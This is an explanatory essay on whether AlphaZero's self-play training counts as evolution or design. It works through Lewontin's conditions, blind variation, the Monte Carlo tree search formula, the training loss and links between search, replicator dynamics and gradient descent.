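# Self-Play Systems Such as AlphaZero: Evolved or Designed, and What Follows for Their Behaviour

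## What "evolved", "designed" and "self-taught" mean

AlphaZero is a computer program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced it in late 2017. It started from random moves and had no human games to learn from. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours and beat a world-champion program in each.

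People give two different descriptions of how programs such as AlphaZero acquire their skill. The first is evolutionary. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) likens the standard method of training such programs to natural selection refining traits in a population, and *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (Nielson and Elton, 2021) classes nearly every algorithm in artificial intelligence as a kind of evolution. The second is an engineer's description, in which a team chose a quantity to minimise and built a machine that minimises it.

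Both "evolved" and "designed" have some basis in fact. Nobody at DeepMind wrote AlphaZero's moves, or even a rule of thumb such as "castle early". But people wrote the program that produced the moves, including its learning method, its structure and the scoring of a finished game. Whether the play counts as evolved or designed depends on what those words cover, and neither has a clear meaning here.

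### Terms from machine learning

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A chess position goes in as a set of numbers, and other numbers come out. Training the network means changing its weights until its output is more useful.

AlphaZero's network has two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability to each available move. In the opening position, it might give 0.4 to advancing the queen's pawn, 0.3 to the king's pawn and almost nothing to a rook's pawn. The value estimates the average result expected from the position, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so 0.5 is halfway between a draw and a win. AlphaZero combines both outputs with search, examining how the game could continue before choosing a move.

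Gradient descent is the usual way to change the weights. Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.2 and the player then loses, which counts as −1. The squared error is 1.44. For each weight, the training program calculates how that error would change if the weight changed slightly. If raising one weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.02, the program lowers that weight a little, and it adjusts all the others the same way in the same step. After millions of such steps over many positions, the network's values come much closer to the results.

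In imitation learning, the error is measured against people's recorded choices. For a position from a grandmaster's game, for example, the error is large if the network's policy gave the grandmaster's move a low probability. In reinforcement learning, the program isn't told the right move. It acts, receives a reward, such as 1 for a win, and adjusts itself to collect more reward.

A program that learns chess this way needs an opponent, and self-play provides one. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play as an agent interacting with copies or past versions of itself. In the simplest case, one network picks the moves for both White and Black and learns from both sides. The term also covers a group of learners training together, since the survey's general scheme draws opponents from a population of policies.

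### Designed moves and designed methods

The strongest chess programs before AlphaZero were designed, in the sense that engineers directly specified their behaviour. Silver and colleagues use Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, as their example. Its evaluation of a position started from features that people had thought of, such as material, pawn structure, king safety, trapped pieces and possession of both bishops. It multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the human world champion in 1997, had a very similar architecture. When a program of this type favours keeping both its bishops, that preference can be traced to a term that a person put in the formula.

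Even so, behaviour can be designed to different degrees, and Stockfish's was never fully designed. Its developers tuned the weights both by hand and automatically, and its search through tens of millions of positions a second finds moves that no developer had in mind.

AlphaZero has no term for the bishops. Silver and colleagues replaced the list of features with a neural network and gave its weights random starting values. They specified the goal and the method of learning but left the behaviour to be found, which makes this a designed learning process. So "designed" describes how AlphaZero learns, but not any particular tendency to favour bishops. Someone can read a hand-written rule and know roughly what the program will do with it, but reading a learning process shows only what the training rewards.

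Neither sense of "designed" covers a network that learned by imitation. A network trained on grandmaster games will answer the king's pawn with the Sicilian Defence because grandmasters do. No engineer wrote that reply into the program, and the training did not have to discover that it is good, because players had worked that out over centuries. Copying people is a third source of behaviour, beside evolution and design, and anyone who sorts programs into only "evolved" and "designed" will misclassify the ones that learned this way.

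Calling a system "self-taught" rules out this third source but little else. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of the full results, uses the term for a system that starts with no knowledge of the game beyond its basic rules and so does not rely on conventional wisdom. The term describes where the training data came from, but leaves open who chose the goal and who built the learner.

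### What makes a process evolution

Biologists and philosophers most often cite the definition in Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions. In the wording Lewontin later settled on, the conditions are roughly as follows.

1. Members of a population differ in some trait (variation).
2. Offspring resemble their parents in that trait more than they resemble unrelated members (heredity).
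3. Members with some versions of the trait leave more offspring than members with others (differences in success that depend on the variation).

The earlier wording required fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why that is too strict. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects anyone's success.

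The conditions are deliberately abstract, so they can be applied to a computer program. They specify no particular mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin notes that either genes or culture would do. They also don't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo natural selection if one divides faster. The change can be quick. In the evening primrose, pollen with one version of a gene outdoes pollen with the other by 2.7 to 1, and Lewontin calculates that this advantage, if unopposed, would cut the losing version to about a tenth in 2.3 generations.

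People tend to forget the heredity condition. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which one type dies of disease faster than another while nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, but this is culling, which is only part of natural selection. Likewise, an engineer who trains ten chess networks and deletes the nine weakest has only culled them. If the engineer then replaces those nine with altered copies of the survivor and keeps repeating the process, all three conditions hold.

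The three conditions don't specify who or what determines which variants do better. It can be something without a purpose, such as drought. Lewontin repeats Darwin's remark that a plant at the edge of a desert struggles for life against dryness. It can also be a pigeon fancier who lets only the birds with the widest tails breed. Godfrey-Smith gives the distinction between natural and artificial selection no theoretical weight within biology, because preference and choice also play a part in many "natural" cases, such as a peahen choosing a mate.

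The distinction between breeding and natural selection matters far more for a machine that people built to do something. A breeder has a goal before the first generation hatches, so we can later check whether the birds met it. We can't do the same for a desert plant that evolved by natural selection, where success just means leaving more descendants, whatever traits bring that about.

A well-known demonstration by the biologist Richard Dawkins is closer to breeding than to natural selection. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) recasts it as a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels and a target phrase from *Hamlet*. Spinning all the wheels once a second until the whole phrase appeared would take about 10²⁵ years. Keeping each correct letter as it turns up shortens the wait to about ten minutes. But someone fixed the phrase in advance, and Arthur notes that natural selection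 has no such target.

Arthur uses the lock mainly to argue that Lewontin's conditions are one case of a broader process, which Arthur calls cumulative selection. There is only one lock and it has no offspring, yet it reaches an improbable result through random changes. Cumulative selection needs features that vary at random, states that differ in how long they last, and enough continuity that each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. It doesn't need populations or reproduction, and Arthur counts neural networks as an example.

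Nielson and Elton define evolution even more broadly. They count a process as evolutionary if it generates candidate solutions by any means and tends to keep the better ones. This includes gradient descent and minimax, the procedure of examining each move, each reply and each reply to the reply. Stockfish and Deep Blue ran a refined form of minimax. Because this definition makes Deep Blue a product of evolution, it can't help anyone decide whether AlphaZero is more of one. Lewontin's conditions are the better test, with Arthur's as a fallback for processes that plainly accumulate improvements but have no population.

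### Blind variation

Lewontin's conditions don't specify where the variants come from. The psychologist Donald Campbell focused on this in a 1960 article on creative thought, which proposed that thinkers, like evolving species, proceed by blind variation and selective retention. *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain* reports that Campbell required a way of introducing variation, a consistent selection process, and a way of preserving and reproducing what was selected. Nielson and Elton retell one of Campbell's examples, the paramecium, a single-celled pond creature. When something blocks its path, it tries one direction after another, regardless of which are open, until it finds an open one and keeps to it.

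"Blind" does not mean "random", though the two are easy to confuse. A paramecium that tried each compass direction in strict order would be just as blind as one that chose directions at random. Simonton (2022) concedes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that he equated the two in earlier work, although Campbell never required randomness. Campbell was partly to blame for the confusion because he gave examples and a few criteria instead of a definition. Much later he tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", but the new term didn't catch on.

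Kronfeldner (2010), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, distinguishes three meanings of "blind" variation. Variation is random, in the strict sense, if all variants are equally likely. Genetic mutation is not random in this sense, since some stretches of a genome mutate more often than others and ultraviolet light raises the rate. Variation is undirected if a variant's chance of arising does not depend on whether it would be an advantage. Mutation is undirected; ultraviolet light, for example, produces more mutations without favouring the helpful ones. Variation is unjustified if nobody knows beforehand whether a given variant is any good.

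A choice can be unjustified without being undirected. A grandmaster considering three candidate moves doesn't yet know which is best, so they are unjustified, but they are far from undirected, because she picked them out of thirty or more legal moves for looking promising. If "blind" meant "unjustified", almost any learner short of omniscience would qualify. Blind variation here therefore has the biologists' meaning of new variants produced without regard to whether they will succeed. Changing a network's weights at random and keeping the result if it plays better is blind in this sense, but calculating beforehand which change will reduce the error is not.

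Scholars disagree about how much evolution depends on variation being blind. *An Analysis of the 'Blind Variation and Selective Retention' Theory of Creativity* (2013) argues that once something biases the variants, the bias explains the change and selection among them no longer does. Godfrey-Smith holds that evolution by natural selection can work on variation that already leans towards what is useful, though selection may then explain less of the outcome. Kronfeldner treats the bias as a matter of degree, with selection having nothing left to do only when every new variant is already the right one. The graded view is more convincing, because if six in ten new variants are improvements, selection still has to remove the other four. Evolution therefore does not require blind variation, but the degree of blindness does indicate how much of the outcome selection explains.

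### The questions to ask of AlphaZero

These definitions turn one vague question into five narrower ones, and the answers need not all point the same way.

- What varies? Among finches it is the birds. In a learning program it could be the weights, the moves it tries in a game, or whole networks.
- What is selected? Keeping a good move is a different thing from keeping a good player.
- What is inherited? One version of a program may hand its weights on to the next, and people may have handed down their games, or only the rules.
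- Who sets the goal? It may be nobody, as with the desert plant, or somebody with a purpose, as with the pigeons.
- Does the process look ahead?

Arthur illustrates the last of these with the word ladder, a puzzle in which HEAD must become TAIL one letter at a time, with a real word at every step. One solution runs HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. The step from TEAL to TELL brings the word no closer to TAIL, but a person takes it because they can see what it makes possible. Natural selection can't look ahead, so it can reach such a step only by chance. For a chess program, we have to ask separately whether it looks ahead during a game and whether the training that produced it did. A program can search ten moves ahead even though its training looks no further than the next small change to the weights.

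## How AlphaZero learns, and what its engineers fixed

AlphaZero looks ahead when it plays, and its training teaches the network to make similar choices without looking ahead. The network's weights start out random, so its first outputs are meaningless. The program improves the network by repeating four steps.

1. In each position of a game, it searches through possible continuations, using the network to decide which ones to examine, and counts how often it examined each move.
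2. It picks a move according to those counts, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends.
3. It stores every position from the game, along with the counts and the final result.
4. A training program draws stored positions at random and changes the weights by gradient descent. The policy moves closer to the counts, and the value moves closer to the result.

The program then plays new games with the updated network. At first, its only reliable information comes from finished games and from lines of search that reach the end of a game, because it scores those by the rules.

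The loop works because search usually finds better moves than the policy that guides it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the difference in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor. The program's Elo rating was 3,055 when it played the policy's top-ranked move and 5,185 when it used search. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Training the network to reproduce the search's choices closes part of this gap, so the next search starts from a better policy. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the same effect in the stored games, where each new game is slightly better than those the network learned from and the oldest games drop out.

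### How the search picks a move to examine

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search. The current position is the root of a tree, and each legal move is a branch to a new position with branches of its own. In each simulation, the program starts at the root and chooses moves until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network gives that position a value and a set of move probabilities. The program then adds the value to the record of every move on the path, reversing its sign at each level because a good position for White is a bad one for Black. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move.

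DeepMind published the algorithm as pseudocode, an outline close to a working program, and erenon (2018), in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, posted a copy. On the way down the tree, the search takes the move with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

- $s$ is a position and $a$ is a legal move in it.
- $Q(s,a)$ is the average value from the simulations that took this move. It is 0 if there were none.
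- $P(s,a)$ is the prior, the probability that the policy gives the move.
- $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have taken the move.
- $N(s)$ is the number that have passed through the position.
- $C(s)$ sets how much weight exploration gets. It equals $\ln\frac{1+N(s)+19652}{19652}+1.25$, which rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 simulations.

Everything after $Q$ is an exploration bonus. It is large for a move to which the policy assigns a high probability, shrinks each time the search examines that move, and grows slowly while the search examines other moves.

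Suppose a player has three legal moves. The policy gives 0.6 to capturing a pawn, 0.3 to castling and 0.1 to retreating a bishop. Before the first simulation, $N(s)$ is 0, so all three scores are 0, and we break the tie in favour of the capture. The values in the last column are invented, and the scores come from the formula with $C = 1.25$.

| Simulation | Score: capture | Score: castle | Score: retreat | Move examined | Value returned |
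|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | capture | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.13 | capture | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.18 | castle | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.22 | castle | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 | castle | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.28 | capture | −0.4 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.31 | castle | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 | castle | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.35 | castle | 0.2 |
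| 10 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | retreat | 0.0 |

The capture looks good until the second simulation, which goes one move deeper and finds a strong reply. The capture's average falls to −0.1, and castling overtakes it. By the sixth simulation, the capture's bonus has grown enough for it to be tried again, with another bad result. The retreat is first tried in the tenth simulation, only because $N(s)$ has been rising while $N(s,a)$ for the retreat stayed at 0.

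The search has now examined the capture three times, castling six times and the retreat once. Their shares of the search are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, whereas the policy had given them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The network will learn from the search's shares.

Stockfish instead assumes the best reply at every turn and passes the resulting evaluation back up the tree. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network better because the errors in its evaluations tend to cancel out over a large part of the tree. A search that always takes the best-looking line tends to pick out the biggest error and pass it up to the root.

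### What the network learns from a game

Gradient descent needs a single number to reduce. For each stored position, AlphaZero uses

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the network's value estimate $v$ and the game's result $z$ for the player to move.

The second term is for the policy. It multiplies each move's share of the search, $\pi$, by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, $p$, then adds up the results and reverses the sign. In the example with three legal moves, the term is 1.11, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the policy matched the search exactly.

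The third term is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the stored games. The penalty is the sum of the squares of all the weights, $\theta$, multiplied by a constant $c$, which the pseudocode sets to 0.0001.

This formula trains the network to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win. No term in it measures how well the network plays, but the network plays better because the next search uses both predictions.

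### Exploration noise

A move with a prior near zero may never get a single simulation, and then the network can't find out that it was good. AlphaZero therefore changes the priors at random before each search in training. At the root of the tree only, it replaces the policy's probability $p_a$ with

$$P(s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_a + \varepsilon\,\eta_a$$

where $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 and the $\eta_a$ are random shares that add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of dividing a whole at random, whose setting $\alpha$ controls how unevenly the shares fall. Silver and colleagues used 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go. A lower setting concentrates the noise on fewer moves, and they lowered it for games with more legal moves.

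Suppose the bishop retreat drew a noise share of 0.8 and the other two moves drew 0.1 each. The retreat's prior would rise from 0.1 to 0.275, and with the same values as before, the search would reach it on the third simulation instead of the tenth. The noise doesn't depend on how good the retreat is, but if simulations return poor values for it, its average drops and the search shifts to other moves.

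Training games have one more source of chance. For the first 30 moves, counting both sides, the program picks each move at random, with probability proportional to its simulation count. After that, it plays the move with the highest count, as it does throughout a match. Leela Chess Zero, a later chess program modelled on AlphaZero, also adds the noise only in its training games, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025).

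### Scale and results

DeepMind published AlphaZero's results twice, first in a 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues, then in the final, peer-reviewed version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). Some figures differ between the two. AlphaZero played Stockfish in chess, Elmo (the 2017 computer champion) in shogi, and AlphaGo Zero in Go. AlphaGo Lee is the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

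| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for self-play, for training | 5,000, 64 | 5,000, 16 |
| Training time in chess, shogi, Go | 9 hours, 12 hours, 34 hours | 9 hours, 12 hours, 13 days |
| Time to pass Stockfish | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Time to pass Elmo | under 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Time to pass AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 30 hours |
| Thinking time in matches | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
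| Against Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Against Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 91.2% wins |
| Against AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | 61% wins |
| Positions per second in chess | 80,000 (Stockfish 70 million) | 60,000 (Stockfish 60 million) |
| Positions per second in shogi | 40,000 (Elmo 35 million) | 60,000 (Elmo 25 million) |

The figures for Go changed most. In the final paper, AlphaZero took 30 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, so the preprint's claim of superhuman play in all three games "within 24 hours" no longer holds for Go. The drop in chess search speed from 80,000 to 60,000 positions a second seems to come from a difference in measurement. Matthew Lai, a member of the AlphaZero team, wrote in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018) that he believed the preprint's figure came from the opening position, while the final one covers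 all moves.

Critics had also objected that the first chess match was unfair to Stockfish. ChessBase, in *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last*, mentions the fixed minute per move and a memory allowance of only 32 megabytes, although Silver and colleagues report one gigabyte. The 2018 match had 1,000 games at long time limits, and Stockfish ran on the same number of processor cores as in its championship. AlphaZero still won about 26 games for every one it lost. It also beat Stockfish when given a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish examined.

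The training times were short because of the amount of hardware. The 5,000 chips that played the games were TPUs, which Google makes for running neural networks. One TPU would have needed about five years to do what they did together in nine hours. In chess they played 44 million games, or more than 1,300 a second. Each of the 700,000 training steps used 4,096 positions. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the method for Go at Facebook in *ELF OpenGo*, and their program took nine days on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to become superhuman.

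Training now takes less computing power. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess program from random weights in two and a half days on eight GPUs, using 3.25 million games. On a scale based on Stockfish 13, the program rates about 3,250 when it runs 100,000 simulations per move. The same network rates about 1,700 without search, so most of the program's strength comes from looking ahead.

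### What people fixed

The engineers made all of the following choices for chess before the first game.

| Part | What they specified |
|---|---|
| Rules | Legal moves, when the game ends and who has won |
| Reward | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, and nothing before the end |
| Length of a game | A draw after 512 moves, counting both sides |
| Starting point | Every game begins from the opening position |
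| Board encoding | 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, showing the pieces in the last eight positions, castling rights, repetitions and so on |
| Move encoding | 4,672 possible moves: 64 starting squares times 73 ways to move |
| Network | A convolutional network with two outputs |
| Search | 800 simulations, the selection formula and its constants |
| Noise | A quarter of the prior at the root, with $\alpha$ at 0.3 |
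| Training | The error formula, a store of the last million games, and steps that become smaller over time, from 0.2 to 0.0002 |

AlphaZero's built-in knowledge went slightly beyond the rules. Silver and colleagues list, among other things, the shape of the board, the typical number of legal moves (to scale the noise) and the typical length of a game (to decide when to call a draw), none of which is advice on how to play.

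The network's structure mattered far more than the encoding of moves. When the team tried a plain list of moves for chess and shogi, training was slightly slower, but the final result was almost identical. For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues compared different networks trained on the same games. Switching to a residual network, in which each group of layers adds a correction to what it receives, gained over 600 Elo points. Combining policy and value in one network gained about another 600.

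AlphaZero kept this structure, which suits Go better than chess. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every point on the board, and a pattern of Go stones means much the same wherever it appears. But in chess, a pawn's options depend on its rank, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. The same network design and nearly the same settings still worked in Go, chess and shogi. The team adjusted only the noise and the schedule of step sizes from game to game, even though shogi has about 10⁷¹ possible positions and chess about 10⁴⁷, according to the estimate in *Learning to Play* (2026).

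One easily missed choice is the starting $Q$ of a move that the search has not yet tried. In AlphaGo Zero, and in the worked example above, it is 0, which counts as a draw. The AlphaZero pseudocode converts a value $v$ into $1-v$ for the other player, which implies a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the same starting 0 counts as a loss, so the search will be slower to try new moves.

Engineers still revise this list. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) attributes part of the method's heavy computation to starting every game from the beginning, and reviews several attempts to start from later positions instead. Braun starts roughly half of the games after a few random moves and the other half from interesting positions in earlier games. Braun's network also has two extra outputs during training, one of which predicts how long the game will last.

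### What they left open

AlphaZero did without the hand-written evaluation, opening book and table of solved endgames that Stockfish-type programs use. It learned its openings through self-play. Each of the 12 most popular human chess openings appeared often in its training games, and their frequency changed during training. In shogi, it often plays one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other, which it departs from on the first move. The engineers didn't set its style of play either. In several games against Stockfish, it gave up pieces for a long-term advantage, although its reward did not depend on pieces.

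### The contest that AlphaZero dropped

AlphaGo Zero had one more step in its loop. After every 1,000 training steps, the new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that version and generated the next self-play games. Otherwise the earlier version kept generating them. This step compared two whole players by how often they won, which the error formula does not do.

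Silver and colleagues set the threshold for replacing the current best network at 55% of games won, so that a new network would not be promoted by luck. Over 400 games, a new network exactly as strong as the current best would pass about one time in fifty. But the threshold also rejects real improvements, since a network that would win 53% of games in the long run would pass only about one time in five.

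AlphaZero has no such contest. The 2017 and 2018 papers both describe a single network that training updates continually, with the latest version always generating the games. In the pseudocode, the program saves a new version every 1,000 steps, and self-play then uses that version without comparing it with the previous one. An updated network therefore plays the next games even if the update made it weaker.

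AlphaZero dropped the contest and still beat AlphaGo Zero in 61% of games after the same number of training steps. This isn't a clean test of the change, however, because AlphaZero also stopped rotating and reflecting each Go position, which had given AlphaGo Zero eight times as much data. Tian and colleagues note that removing the evaluation step makes the system much simpler and allows new networks to be used immediately.

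Other programs kept the contest, including one described in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), which used the same test of 400 games and a 55% win rate to decide which network to promote. That program was trained to maximise its score, but the contest counted only wins, so training and promotion had different goals.

Without a contest, progress can be uneven. In their rebuilt version of AlphaZero, Tian and colleagues found that the network's strength against other networks varied a great deal during training, even after they lowered the learning rate. A rating that compared each version only with the one before it rose fairly steadily, but a tournament among all the versions showed that the network had become weaker between steps 300,000 and 400,000. Training ran for 1.5 million steps, and the team chose the version from step 1.29 million as their final player after comparing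 versions in pairs.

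## Whether AlphaZero's training is variation and selection

AlphaZero's training has no contest between networks, so it never selects the better of two players. But its search favours some moves over others, and the network learns to reproduce the search's choices. The strongest formal argument that AlphaZero evolves starts with an equation for how each move's share of the search changes.

### How search changes a move's share

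Engineers put AlphaZero's search formula together by hand, and researchers only partly understood why it worked so well. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, supplied much of the explanation. They showed that the shares of simulations it gives to the moves in a position come close to

$$\bar{\pi}(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\pi(a)}{\alpha-q(a)}$$

- $\pi(a)$ is the policy's probability for move $a$ before the search, and $\bar{\pi}(a)$ is the move's share of the search.
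- $q(a)$ is the average value that the search has found for the move.
- $\lambda$ sets how closely the search keeps to the policy. For $N$ simulations and $A$ legal moves, it equals $C\sqrt{N}/(A+N)$, which shrinks towards zero in a long search.
- $\alpha$ is whatever number makes the new shares add up to 1.

So the search multiplies each move's old share by $\lambda/(\alpha-q)$, a factor that rises with the move's value $q$. Selection changes the share of each type in a population in much the same way.

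*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) gives a short derivation of the formula for each move's share of visits, $\bar{\pi}(a)$. The search always picks the move with the highest score, and each visit lowers that move's exploration bonus, so the scores converge over a long search. If we ignore a 1 in the bonus's denominator, a move's score is $q(a)+\lambda\pi(a)/\bar{\pi}(a)$. Setting every score to the same number, $\alpha$, and solving gives $\bar{\pi}(a)=\lambda\pi(a)/(\alpha-q(a))$. These shares also give the best balance between a high expected value and staying close to the policy, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from it.

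Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to a rook move, 0.3 to a knight move and 0.2 to a pawn push, and the search finds that their values are 0, 0.2 and 0.6. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is about 0.82.

| Move | Value | Old share | Factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook move | 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Knight move | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Pawn push | 0.6 | 0.20 | 2.27 | 0.45 |

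If the network learned these shares exactly and the values stayed the same, the next two searches would raise the pawn push's share to 0.67 and then to 0.82. The gains compound, as they do when a favoured type spreads through a population.

AlphaZero's real searches change the move probabilities far more than this. With three legal moves, 800 simulations and AlphaZero's own constant, $\lambda$ would be about 0.045, and a single search would raise the probability of the pawn push from 0.2 to about 0.93.

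The formula is a good approximation even for very short searches. In the earlier ten-simulation example, it gives the capture, castling and the bishop retreat shares of 0.33, 0.59 and 0.09, while the search produced 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Grill and colleagues also calculate a limit on the error, assuming the formula's shares stay fixed during the search. With 30 legal moves and 800 simulations, each move's share is off by at most about 3.5 percentage points.

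Programs that compute the formula directly do at least as well as those that count visits. Grill and colleagues found that a direct version beat the original on Atari video games and control tasks, and they expected the biggest gains when the search is short. Frankston and Howard trained networks for Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello with a search built on the formula, and these matched conventionally trained networks in about a third of the training time. The search therefore seems to depend on multiplying the shares, and counting visits is just one way to do that.

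Grill and colleagues derived the formula to connect AlphaZero with other reinforcement learning methods. They do not claim that it describes selection among moves. That interpretation is an inference from their result.

### The replicator equation

The replicator equation, the standard formula for selection, has the same ingredients:

$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt}=\pi(a)\,\big[u(a)-\bar{u}\big]$$

The left side is the rate at which the share of type $a$ grows. On the right, $u(a)$ is the type's success and $\bar{u}$ is the average success in the population.

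Biologists use the equation for populations, but it can describe a single learner equally well. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) explain why in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*. If half the people in a crowd always play rock and the other half always play paper, someone picked at random is as likely to play rock as a single player who plays rock half the time and paper the other half.

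The replicator equation and the search formula don't agree exactly. In the example above, the average value under the old shares is 0.18. The knight move's value is 0.2, slightly above that average, so its share grows at first under the replicator equation. In the search, its share shrinks from 0.30 to 0.24, because a move gains share there only if its value is above the average under the *new* shares, which is 0.32.

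This is mostly due to step size. Under the replicator equation, the knight move's share would also start to shrink once the pawn push had raised the average above 0.2. The search makes that whole change in one step. With $\lambda$ at 5, the step is so small that the average reaches only 0.19, and the knight move gains share under both rules.

Other ways of learning from reward are further from selection. Policy gradient, one of the most common, changes the weights in the direction that most increases the expected reward. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared it with the replicator equation and found an extra factor. A policy usually stores a score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. In the simplest case, policy gradient changes each score by

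$$\eta\,\pi(a)\,\big[u(a)-\bar{u}\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This looks just like the right side of the replicator equation, and Bouteiller and colleagues point out the resemblance. But it applies to the scores, and converting them into probabilities brings in $\pi(a)$ a second time. An unlikely move therefore gains very slowly, however good it is. In the three-move example, the replicator equation raises the pawn push's share at a rate of 0.084 and policy gradient at only 0.022.

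Hennes and colleagues use the game of matching pennies to show how much this can matter. Two players each choose heads or tails. The "even" player wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so always playing tails would earn the even player 0.2 per round on average. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less a learner earns than it would have with the best fixed choice.

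One of the learners was Hedge, an algorithm that adds each choice's reward to its score without the extra factor. When its steps are tiny, Hedge becomes the replicator equation. Its regret stayed almost constant however many rounds it played, while policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The researchers then added a useless third choice that always forfeits the round. Hedge's regret remained constant, but policy gradient's now grew in proportion to the number of rounds. By the time the opponent switched to tails, policy gradient had made tails very unlikely, and the extra factor slowed its recovery.

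AlphaZero largely avoids this problem because its network learns from the search. Training changes each move's score in proportion to the move's share of the search minus its probability under the policy. Suppose the policy gives 0.01 to a winning move and 0.99 to a losing one, and the simulations return the right values. After 800 simulations, the winning move has a share of about 0.98, so its score rises by about 0.97 times the step size. Policy gradient would raise it by only 0.02 times the step size.

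This depends on the search examining the move. Grill and colleagues note that a move's share can't increase if the search never simulates it, and that when there are many legal moves and few simulations, some moves are never simulated.

### Random mutation and gradient descent

The search formula describes moves, but training changes the network's weights by gradient descent. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that a simple kind of blind variation follows the same path on average, even though gradient descent calculates which way to change each weight and blind variation does not.

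Their procedure works on a single network.

1. Add a small random number to every weight, with increases and decreases equally likely.
2. Measure the error with the new weights.
3. If the error hasn't risen, keep the new weights. If it has risen by $\Delta U$, keep them with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$, and otherwise return to the old ones.
4. Repeat.

The number $\beta$ sets how strict the test is. If increasing a weight by 0.01 raises the error by 0.02, each mutation moves the weight up or down by 0.01, and $\beta$ is 10, the procedure keeps every decrease and 82% of the increases. The weight then falls by an average of about 0.0009 per trial. Gradient descent with the matching step size would lower it by 0.001, and the difference shrinks as the mutations get smaller.

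A single run of the procedure follows gradient descent with random noise added, and the average of many independent runs follows it without the noise. If the test rejects every increase in error, the average path still goes in the direction of the gradient, but the length of each step no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

The proof shows an exact match only for vanishingly small mutations, although Whitelam and colleagues also observed the match in simulations with larger ones, for both shallow and deep networks. The proof also requires the error to be a fixed function of the weights. AlphaZero's error function changes as new games replace old ones in its store, so the result applies to AlphaZero only over short stretches of training. Finally, the proof covers a single network whose mutations pass or fail a test. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, such as those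 with populations of communicating networks or changes to a network's structure, don't reduce to simple gradient descent.

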